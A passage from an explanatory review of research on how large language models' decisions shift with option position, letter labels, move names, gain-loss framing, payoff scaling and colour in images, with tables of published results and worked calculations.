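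Position effects can also change when a model is updated. Placing a product in the top row lowered its odds of being bought by about 7% in a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised them by about 80% in the official release that replaced it. In the official release, the increase also grew from about 40% in August 2025 to 90% in late September, while the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

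Position also affected the agents' choices when they received the same eight products as a text-only JSON list instead of a screenshot. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first of eight identical products 30% of the time and the last 4%. GPT-4.1 would choose the first 27% of the time and each of the others between 8% and 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third most often, at 22%, but this estimate comes from only 100 pages per category.

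### Asking the agent to ignore position

As an obvious remedy, Allouah and colleagues added "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the prompt and reran the screenshot experiment. In a further run, they also told the agent that the user was price sensitive. The table shows how much placement in the top row multiplied the odds of a purchase.

| Model | Original prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told that the user is price sensitive |
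|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Most of the effect remained despite the instruction. Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant change for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4's decrease was small but probably real, since it is more than three times the standard error of the difference, based on their own standard errors. The instruction wasn't much more effective with the text-only list, where Claude Sonnet 4's estimate for first place fell from 2.010 to 1.947.

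Mentioning price helped more, perhaps because it gave the agent a clearer reason to prefer one product. Asking for "a good product for a typical person" leaves many products nearly tied, and multiplying the odds by a fixed number changes the probability most when the agent has no strong preference. For example, if Claude Sonnet 4 would buy a product 10% of the time from the bottom row, multiplying its odds by 3.4 raises this to 27%, while a product it would buy 90% of the time rises only to 97%. With the text-only list, GPT-4.1's preference for first place disappeared when the prompt said that the user cared about price.

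### An order effect that repetition doesn't reveal

In the shop experiment, prices and ratings changed from page to page along with the positions, so it measures an average effect and doesn't show which purchases a new order would reverse. Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the permitted answers and changed nothing else in the request.

GPT-6 Luna Decisions never changed its answer to an identical request, but reversing the order of the possible answers changed 23% of its row classifications, 12% of its verdicts on claims about tables, and 22% of its anomaly decisions. Between 92% and 100% of the changes were to the answer that now came first.

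When only two answers are permitted, a change of this kind means the model picked the first answer both times. A claim about a table is either supported or refuted, so on 11% to 12% of the claims the model gave whichever verdict the request listed first.

Near-ties explain only some of the order effect. Reversing the answers changed 14% of the classifications to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.8, so order mattered even when the model wasn't indifferent. In contrast, when Buchanan and Foster's models chose between portfolios, position never decided a choice in which one portfolio was plainly better, though a probability of 0.8 doesn't mean that an option is plainly better.

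The other three decision models, Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, were much steadier. Reordering or renaming the answers changed 2% to 8% of their row classifications, compared with 14% to 30% for the text-writing models Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Part of Clef's stability comes from ordinary software that sorts the answers before the model reads them. Kev-27B changed far fewer decisions than Qwen3.8-27B, the model its developer trained it from.

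### How four prompts separate position from letter

Imagine an agent choosing between the two options from the first section, a 70% chance of $100 and a sure $60. An experimenter can vary which option comes first and, separately, which is labeled A, giving four prompts. The last column shows how often this imaginary agent chooses the risky option.

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Chooses the risky option |
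|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: risky | B: sure | 85% |
| 2 | B: risky | A: sure | 45% |
| 3 | B: sure | A: risky | 75% |
| 4 | A: sure | B: risky | 35% |

The agent chooses the risky option an average of 65% of the time when the prompt lists it first (prompts 1 and 2) and 55% when the prompt lists it second (3 and 4), so the effect of position is 10 percentage points. It chooses the risky option an average of 80% of the time when that option is called A (1 and 3) and 40% when it is called B (2 and 4), so the effect of the letter is 40 points. The average of all four prompts, 60%, is the best estimate of how often the agent would choose the risky option without either bias.

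Many experimenters use only two of these prompts. If they swap the gambles but always call the first line A, they compare prompts 1 and 4 and find a difference of 50 points, which they might attribute entirely to position. If each gamble keeps its letter when it moves, they compare prompts 1 and 3, find a difference of 10 points and miss the larger label bias. Experimenters who use all four prompts can also check whether the biases interact. In this example, position has a 10-point effect whichever letter the risky option has, but it might affect a real model under only one labelling.

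Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) used this design in an early study, *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* They gave models two games, one of them a prisoner's dilemma, with moves called A and B. They varied which letter came first, which letter stood for cooperation, and whether the models were told that each player cared about its own gain or the common gain. They ran each combination 100 times. Because every combination appears equally often, a model with no bias towards a position or a letter would choose the first move half the time and the letter A half the time. The table gives the percentages for the prisoner's dilemma when the models answered without reasoning first.

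| Model | Chose the first move | Chose A | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 55 | 20 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 53 | 72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75 | 75 | 50 |

GPT-3.5 mostly chose by position, while GPT-4o tended to choose the second move whichever letter it had. Herr and colleagues say GPT-4-Turbo also favoured the second position, but in this condition it favoured the letter B, choosing B in 75% of answers when B came second and 85% when B came first.

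The payoffs did not affect Llama-3-8B's choices. It always answered A when the prompt told it to care about its own gain, and always chose whichever letter came first when told to care about the common gain. A single average would have hidden this by showing a model that cooperates half of the time.

When the models reasoned before choosing, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B chose the first move about half of the time, but GPT-4o still chose it only 29% of the time. These models are now old, so the study is useful today mostly for its design.

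### A bias towards the letter A

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) separated the effect of a move's letter from the effect of its position in three more recent models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Each model repeatedly played a game with two moves, A and B, against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so neither letter was the better move on average.

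The researchers also trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity. They used this estimate to calculate the best reply and compared it with the language model's own choice in 1,000 games. The language model often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when that reply was A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely from game to game when it was B.

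To test whether this was a preference for the move listed first, the researchers listed B before A. The extra probability stayed with the letter A, so they call the effect an action-letter bias. They don't specify in their chart captions which of the three models the charts show, so it is unclear whether all three have the bias to the same degree.

The letters seemed to affect the model's final choice more than they affected its internal information about the game. When the researchers renamed the moves Z and Y, or swapped A and B, the probe estimated the opponent's strategy about as accurately as before. Writing the estimate into the prompt reduced the letter bias, and the model gave B a higher probability when B was the best reply. Without that prompt, the model didn't fully use its information about the opponent. Playing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned the models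 more in about 95% of games, and the letter bias accounts for part of the difference.

### Choosing letters to set a cooperation rate

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the effect of option letters in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, where they trained one agent to steer how another agent learns. They needed opponents that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, so they kept the payoffs fixed and looked for letters that would produce these rates.

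There are 325 pairs of capital letters (26 × 25 / 2). For each pair, the researchers calculated how likely a small Google model, gemma-2-2b-it, was to cooperate in the opening round and after each of the four possible results of a round. They then picked the pair that came closest to each target:

| Target | Letter for cooperating | Letter for defecting | Cooperation in the opening round | Average over all five situations |
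|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | H | K | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | N | Y | 68% | 66% |
| 25% | I | X | 12% | 33% |

Only the letters differed between these prompts, yet cooperation in the first round ranged from 12% to 68%. These results come from a deliberate search, so two letters picked at random would usually differ by less. But the search shows how far an experimenter could move a result by choosing convenient labels. It also casts doubt on whether any letters are arbitrary. For example, N and Y often stand for "no" and "yes", and a model may have learned that association.

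The order of the moves also affected this model's choices. When the researchers reversed the order in three games, both players began by cooperating, calling heads or swerving, depending on the game, in about 99% of rounds. These moves have little in common except that the reversed prompts listed them second.

Training can remove such a difference or make it permanent. The agents that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained to steer others took nearly everything from their opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, whichever letters the opponents started with. But the winner depended on the letters when two ordinary learners played chicken, a game with two stable outcomes, each favouring a different player. Only one of the learners could see a summary of earlier rounds. When both used S for swerving and G for going straight, the learner with the summary averaged 2.60 points a round and the other 1.38.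 When the researchers changed only the other learner's letters, to N and M, the learner with the summary averaged 1.00 and the other 3.00 in all five runs. The first test alone would have suggested that the summary helped.

### When the name has a meaning

Unlike an arbitrary letter, a word such as "cooperate" describes the option. But replacing one clear name with another often doesn't change the content. Zhang and colleagues replaced "no" and "yes" with A and B, keeping the description of each answer, and in another version used "false" and "true". Renaming the answers changed between 8% and 17% of the decisions made by GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

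A harder test keeps the familiar names but changes what they stand for. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, did this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison. In the usual version, two cooperators serve 1 year each and two defectors 3 years each, while a lone defector goes free and the other player serves 5 years. In the swapped version, "cooperate" and "defect" trade consequences. An agent that chooses based on the consequences should defect in the swapped version as often as it cooperated in the usual one, so its two defection rates should add up to 100%.

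Ong tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, with three prompts. The first named the game, the second left out its name but kept "prisoners", "cooperate" and "defect", and the third called cooperating X and defecting Y. The table gives the percentage of 20 runs in which the model defected in the first round.

| Model and prompt | Usual payoffs, direct answer | Swapped payoffs, direct answer | Usual payoffs, reasoning first | Swapped payoffs, reasoning first |
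|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, game named | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, game not named | 0 | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, X and Y | 25 | 70 | 5 | 100 |
| Mistral-Nemo, game named | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Nemo, game not named | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Mistral-Nemo, X and Y | 0 | 90 | 11 | 75 |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate". With the usual payoffs, this choice gives up a personal advantage for a better joint result. With the swapped payoffs, "cooperate" is the selfish move. A player who chooses it serves fewer years in prison whatever the other player does, but if both choose it, each serves 3 years instead of 1. No consistent preference about prison terms explains both choices. In their written reasoning, both models cited tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating, and didn't adjust it to the swapped payoffs.

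Leaving out the game's name partly helped GPT-4o. When it reasoned first, it identified the game from the description, and in one example it wrote that a lone defector goes free, which the swapped rules contradict. Mistral-Nemo's behaviour hardly changed. Both models followed the payoffs only when the moves were called X and Y, where each pair of rates adds up to between 86% and 105%. That prompt also replaced years in prison with dollars and no longer mentioned prisoners, so the names of the moves may not be the only reason for the improvement.

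A test with only the usual payoffs would have made the names look almost harmless, since replacing them with X and Y raised defection by at most 25 points. The problem appeared only when the payoffs no longer matched the familiar story. By contrast, Herr and colleagues found that adding the names of the standard games to GPT-4o's prompts weakened the model's biases, probably because it could rely on what it already knew about the games. A familiar name can therefore make a model's choices more stable but less responsive to unusual terms. An agent that negotiates contracts might have the same trouble with a clause that has a standard title but non-standard contents.

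### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

People also respond to names. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a series of such experiments, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma study by Liberman and colleagues. In one experiment with American students and another with Israeli pilots, players cooperated more often when the experimenters called the game the "Community Game" than when they called the same game the "Wall Street Game". The name affected both the first move and the game as a whole. People who tried to predict the players' behavior from their reputations greatly underestimated the effect of the name and failed to tell cooperators from defectors.

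The names of moves also affect what people choose. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People were more likely to refuse a low offer when the experimenters called this rejecting the offer than when they called it decreasing the proposer's payoff. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give, people were less generous when the word for giving was "boost" instead of "donate".

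These experiments and Ong's test for different failures. Liberman and colleagues changed the game's name but not its payoffs, to see whether choices would change without a reason in the payoffs. Ong exchanged the payoffs under the same names, to see whether choices would fail to change when they should. A person who cooperates more when a game is called the Community Game can still read its payoffs carefully.

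That person may have a good reason, because if both players see the name, each can expect the other to be more cooperative. In a repeated game, this makes it more worthwhile to start by cooperating. That reasoning doesn't justify GPT-4o's answers in the swapped game, because the model relied on the usual meaning of "cooperate" when the prompt stated a different one.

Capraro and colleagues argue that people care about the words used as well as the outcomes. They asked GPT-4 to rate how positive each action sounded in 61 sets of instructions for the dictator game, and found that these ratings helped to explain how people behaved. On this view, someone who would "donate" but not "boost" isn't making a mistake about the money. An agent acting for that person would need information about how the person feels about the two words, and its own response to them would be a poor guide.

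## Does it matter whether the same numbers are stated as gains, as losses or in other units?

A language model often gives more cautious advice when a prompt gives the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, though the advice seldom changes from "yes" to "no". Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number also changes what some models do, but the direction of the change differs between models.

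### The same odds as success or as failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested gain-loss framing on requests for advice. Its benchmark, FRAMEBENCH-HPS, has 240 scenarios about health, money, legal disputes, and education and careers. In one, somebody with $20,000 in savings is thinking of investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain version gives the investment "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", while the loss version gives it "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive financial outcome". Both versions end by asking the model what to do.

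The two percentages add up to 100%, so the gain and loss wordings are equivalent. Each scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success and in three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts. The third wording is meant to be neutral, but it still names the favourable outcome, so the main comparison is between the gain and loss wordings.

Seven models had to recommend yes, no or uncertain for an action and rate its risk from 1 to 5. There were 6,644 combinations of model, scenario and probability with valid answers in all three wordings.

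| Recommendation, gain wording → loss wording | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,491 | 67.6% |
| Uncertain → no | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| Yes → uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| Other changes to or from uncertain | 129 | 1.9% |
| Between yes and no | 42 | 0.6% |

The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of groups. Of these changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of groups switched between yes and no. In at least 92% of all changes, the recommendation was more cautious under the loss wording. Random changes would have gone in each direction about equally often.

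To measure the randomness in the models' answers, the researchers rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and sent each prompt three times to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. When every prompt stated both probabilities, disagreement between the two wordings fell to about the same rate as disagreement between repeated answers to the same prompt.

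All seven models changed some of their advice in the main test:

| Model | Any change | Between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
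| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

This ranking may not hold for other prompts. With the conversational prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 32% of its recommendations and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 14%, the reverse of their order in the table.

Loss wording raised the risk ratings most when success was unlikely, adding 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success but only 0.11 at 80%. This may be because the gain wording never mentions failure, which is a bigger omission when failure is likely. Three people also scored 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced which. On average, they rated the advice given in response to the loss wording as riskier in tone (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and more directive.

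### Two opposite verdicts from the same answers

The same data can show high or low consistency, depending on which changes are counted. Wording changed almost a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.6's recommendations and nearly two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's. But if only reversals between yes and no are counted, Claude is perfectly consistent and GPT-4o-mini is consistent 98% of the time.

How often wording changes an agent's action depends on what the agent does with an "uncertain" answer. If it invests only after a clear yes, a change from yes to uncertain stops the investment, but a change from uncertain to no makes no difference. The counts above imply that wording would then change the action in 11% to 13% of groups. If the agent invests unless the answer is no, wording would change the action in 20% to 22%. These ranges allow for every possible split of the 129 less common changes. If the agent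 refers uncertain cases to a person, wording would change the action in all 32.4%.

These figures don't measure whether the advice was good. Most of the scenarios leave out information needed for a full answer, such as how much the startup might return, so "uncertain" is often a sensible reply. The problem is that the same model gave that reply under one wording and not under the other.

Framing can change a decision model's confidence even when it barely changes the model's choices. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave the disease problem to a decision model called Jev. Jev favoured the certain option in 100% of answers under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, but the probability it gave that option fell from about 95% to about 61%. Software that acts only on answers above 80% would therefore act under the gain wording but not under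 the loss wording.

In an edited version of the problem, Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times, and loss wording made the gamble 11 points *less* probable. The famous problem therefore poorly predicts how wording affects Jev elsewhere.

### When the model has to choose

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, did not allow an "uncertain" answer. Their four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of municipal equipment or 600 hectares of land at risk. The sure option saved a third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved either everything or nothing. Every topic appeared in both gain and loss wordings, and the order of the options was random. The table shows how often each model chose the sure option.

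| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points | Gap when the model could read four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

GPT-4o-mini was tested in both studies. It switched between yes and no in only 2% of the FRAMEBENCH-HPS groups, but in the other study loss wording cut its support for the sure option by 60 points. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since one is a decision about whether to act and the other is a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. The answer format may also contribute, because a model that can't answer "uncertain" can only switch to the other option.

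The gaps are on either side of the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When the students read little or nothing more about the options before deciding, 69% of their decisions favoured the sure option under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. This comparison is weaker than the one for the models, because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and the loss scenarios were about different topics.

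The cards in the last column give further details of the two options, such as cost, timing and the worst case. Reading them reduced the gap for most models, but not necessarily by making the models less sensitive to the wording. Most of the details counted against the gamble, which gave a model that gambles under loss wording a new reason to switch to the sure option. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew slightly instead.

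Without cards, paraphrasing a scenario while keeping its frame also changed the gap, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario described in deaths, which was the most similar to the disease problem. All six models answered without reasoning first, and Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were much less sensitive to the frame.

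### A vote on survival

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* uses two prompts for a group vote that are harder to treat as equivalent. In both, everyone alive must choose A or B. In the first prompt, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, anyone who chooses B dies if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B.

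Each model answered each prompt five times. The table shows how often each family of models chose B.

| Family | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8% | 98% |
| Llama | 11% | 100% |
| Qwen | 6% | 78% |
| Gemini | 0% | 67% |
| GPT | 2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 60% |
| GLM | 16% | 62% |
| Grok | 35% | 53% |

The rules are the same in both prompts, except that the second doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie, which hardly matters in a vote of billions. A is the safe choice under both, but only the first prompt states this outright, so readers of the second have to work it out. The promise that everyone will survive appears only in the second prompt, where it is attached to B.

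A model whose only goal is its own survival should choose A both times. One whose goal is to save the people who choose B should estimate how many others will choose B, and the wording could affect that estimate if the model expects everyone to read the same prompt. The same reasoning could justify cooperating more in the Community Game. The models could answer only with a letter, so the experiment doesn't show whether they reasoned this way.

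The paper's totals are also inconsistent. The family counts add up to 9% and 73% for B, compared with the 4.3% and 68.8% given in the first section, and they imply 89 models, while the list of models has 93. These discrepancies make the exact figures uncertain, but they are far too small to explain a shift of more than 60 points.

### Multiplying every payoff

Numbers can also change size without changing a game. Suppose defecting earns d more than cooperating against some move by the other player, and a researcher multiplies every payoff u by a positive number λ. Then

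λu(defect) − λu(cooperate) = λd,

which is positive whenever d is. Defecting still earns more, and the same holds for every other comparison between outcomes. Adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing either, because it cancels out of the subtraction. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) has a short proof covering both changes.

Scaling also leaves expected values in the same order. In the game used below, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets a penalty of 10 and the defector gets 0. If the other player matches an agent's choice with probability p, the agent's expected penalty is 10 − 8p for cooperating and 6p for defecting. Cooperating therefore has the lower expected penalty when p is above 5/7, the same threshold as in the canonical game. Multiplying both expected penalties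 by λ doesn't change this threshold.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues multiplied the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and changed nothing else in the prompt. Each of five models played ten-round games against a copy of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The table shows the percentage of decisions that were cooperative at six of the factors, and the range over all ten.

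| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |

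All five ranges are larger than chance would produce. Averaging the models would hide much of this variation, because some became more cooperative as the numbers grew and others became less cooperative. The scale mattered from the first move, when an agent had seen only the payoffs and its instructions. Grok's cooperation in the opening round varied by 76 points, so retaliation during the game can't explain the whole effect.

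The effect also depended on the language. GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate rose from 45% to 86% between factors 0.01 and 1 in English, but fell from 75% to 55% in French. Grok's rate in English was 14% at the smallest factor and 100% at the largest, while Qwen's rate in French varied by no more than about 8 points.

Comparisons with Chinese and Arabic are less reliable because those prompts describe the numbers as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. An agent that went for larger numbers would always choose the move that counts as cooperation, since 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0. Signs are easy to mix up in this game. In an earlier test with three factors on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) ranked 10 as the best outcome, which doesn't fit its labels for the moves. The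 current paper treats the numbers as penalties throughout.

The averages also combine two kinds of agent, because each prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At factors 0.01 and 0.1, where no penalty is above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. At larger factors, Claude and Gemini switched to cooperating more when the prompt called them cooperative. Qwen's steady average combines a cooperation rate of about 7% for "cooperative" agents with one of about 80% for "selfish" agents. Han and colleagues suspect that Qwen and Grok took "cooperative" to mean helping the police, since the game is set in an interrogation.

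### Larger numbers or higher stakes?

The prompts didn't mention a change of unit, so a penalty of 10,000 could mean a much harsher punishment than a penalty of 10. If an agent places a fixed value on being cooperative, that value would outweigh avoiding a penalty of 0.02 but not a penalty of 2,000, so the agent should cooperate less as the numbers grow.

Qwen's results tend in this direction, but Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano moved in the opposite one. Grok's rate also fell from 82% at a factor of 0.25 to 63% at 0.5, then rose to 81% at 1, which is hard to read as a steady response to stakes. In the human experiments that Han and colleagues review, by contrast, larger stakes usually have modest effects that go in the same direction within a given game, and these effects are clearest when the sums are large compared with people's incomes. Much of the change in the models came at or below the original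 scale, where a person would probably find the penalties trivial.

Models might instead be less sensitive to differences between large numbers. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. For the nine models with further training after learning to predict text, the ratings grew more slowly than the sums, and the flattening was stronger than the standard estimate for people. Yet this kind of curve can't explain the results by itself. If a sum x has a value of x^ρ, multiplying it by λ gives

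(λx)^ρ = λ^ρ x^ρ,

so every value grows by the same factor. With ρ at 0.5, a sure $60 is worth 7.7 and a 70% chance of $100 is worth 7.0. With sums a hundred times larger, the values are 77 and 70, and the agent still takes the sure option. The choice can change only if something else stays fixed, such as the agent's existing wealth or the wording of its persona.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 had no qualitative effect on the models' decisions. This seems consistent with the scaling study, where the five models above also changed little between factors 1 and 10, by 7 points at most. The largest changes in the scaling study came from shrinking the penalties, which *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* didn't try.

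Han and colleagues also checked whether the number of digits was responsible. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writing a penalty with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the factor from 0.1 to 1 with three decimal places changed it by almost 10. In this model, the value of the number mattered more than its length. The check can't separate the effect of units from the effect of stakes, because the apparent stakes rose with the value.

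Naming the unit would let an experimenter separate the effect of a penalty's number from the effect of its value. The experimenter could compare a penalty of 10 dollars with one of 1,000 cents, which has the same value, and then with one of 10 cents, which has the same number but a lower value. Only a different response to the 1,000-cent penalty would violate decision invariance. Models may not reliably treat equal amounts in different units as equal. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that when models compared lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, their answers fitted rough cues from the numbers and units better than exact conversion, and they made more errors when the lengths were close.

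The distinction matters less to someone deciding how far to trust an agent with money. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models' attitudes to risk were inconsistent across financial stakes, though it notes that people might want an agent to be more careful with larger sums. Either way, a trial with $1,000 would be a poor guide to how an agent will manage someone's retirement savings.

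## Do colour and chart type change the decisions of models that read images?

Colour and chart type have both changed the decisions of models that read images, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. In the clearest test of colour, swapping red and green in a payoff matrix cut one model's cooperation from 62% to under 4% and had no detectable effect on two others. All three models are now old. The evidence on charts is more recent, but much of it comes from tasks with a right answer and no payoffs.

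### One matrix in two colourings

Ong showed models an image of a prisoner's dilemma matrix. One version had mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, and the other swapped the colours. The prompt called the moves C and D and asked for a single letter. Each model made 1,000 choices with each version.

| Model | Cooperated, cooperation green | Cooperated, cooperation red | Fall in points | Phi |
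|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 987 | 918 | 6.9 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 983 | 979 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 620 | 36 | 58.4 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 592 | 537 | 5.5 | 0.06 |
| Pixtral-12B | 970 | 877 | 9.3 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 418 | 400 | 1.8 | 0.02 |

All six models cooperated less when cooperation was red, but the differences for Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.2 could easily be due to chance. For LLaMA 3.2, the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to 6.1 points, so an effect as large as Qwen's is possible. Claude's interval is much narrower, from about −0.8 to 1.6 points.

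Priming changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's defection rate by 58 points, far more than the "roughly only 5-10%" that Ong reports when suggesting that priming may not be a serious concern for some uses. Ong's figure fits GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral-12B fairly well.

### Calculating phi for Gemini

The last column gives the phi coefficient, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no variables go together. Here it would be 0 if the shading made no difference and 1 if the shading determined every choice. The calculation starts from Gemini's four counts.

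| | Cooperated | Defected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation green | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |
| Cooperation red | 36 | 964 | 1,000 |
| Total | 656 | 1,344 | 2,000 |

Multiplying along one diagonal gives 620 × 964 = 597,680, and along the other 380 × 36 = 13,680. The difference is 584,000. Phi divides this by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

φ = 584,000 / √(1,000 × 1,000 × 656 × 1,344) ≈ 584,000 / 938,970 ≈ 0.62.

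Ong treats a phi above 0.5 as a large effect, and only Gemini's is that high. Phi also depends on how common each choice is. The defection rates of GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 VL rose by similar amounts, 6.9 and 5.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o's phi is almost three times as high. GPT-4o hardly ever defected when cooperation was green, so its defections rose more than sixfold, from 13 to 82, while Qwen's rose from 408 to 463.

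### What the colour experiment leaves open

Ong used a single pair of images, so we can't estimate whether or how much the effect would change with another shade of green or another font. Ong also didn't include an unshaded matrix for comparison, so the results don't show whether the models favoured green or avoided red.

The prompt described a repeated game but included no earlier rounds, so every answer was an opening move. Repeated play could increase or remove a colour effect, as it did with the effects of persona formats.

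The cooperation rates are hard to interpret because the payoffs were dollars lost. As in the study of payoff scaling, a model that mistook losses for winnings would have a selfish reason to cooperate, so GPT-4o's 99% cooperation rate may not reflect goodwill. This mistake alone can't explain the colour effect, because the numbers were the same under both shadings.

A model might also assume, as with the name "Community Game", that its opponent sees the same colours and will aim for the green cell. The prompt didn't say what the opponent could see, and the models answered with only one letter, so the experiment can't show whether they assumed this.

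Sensitivity to colour doesn't predict sensitivity to other images. In a companion experiment, Ong put the payoffs in the text and added an unrelated picture of someone being either kind and helpful or selfish and aggressive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the colours had not affected, defected in an average of 3 choices out of 200 with the kind pictures and 14 with the aggressive ones. Gemini's average rose only from 183 to 193. LLaMA 3.2 was again unaffected. Adding the words "Ignoring the image" to the prompt clearly reduced the difference only for GPT-4o, and this instruction can't be used when the image contains the payoffs.

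### Hiding parts of the image

A vision-language model divides an image into patches and turns them into visual tokens, which it processes along with the words. Ong tested whether hiding some of these tokens would remove the colour but leave the numbers. The method requires access to a model's internals, and Ong applied it only to Pixtral-12B. The prompt no longer explained the payoffs in words, so the model had to read them from the matrix. Before any tokens were hidden, the model defected 4 times in 1,000 when cooperation was shown in green and 81 times when it was shown in red.

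Ong then removed between 50% and 90% of the visual tokens. One method removed the tokens that received the least attention when the model was about to answer, and another removed those least related to the instructions. At each level of removal, Ong also asked eight simple questions about each matrix, such as what was the most that player A could lose in a round.

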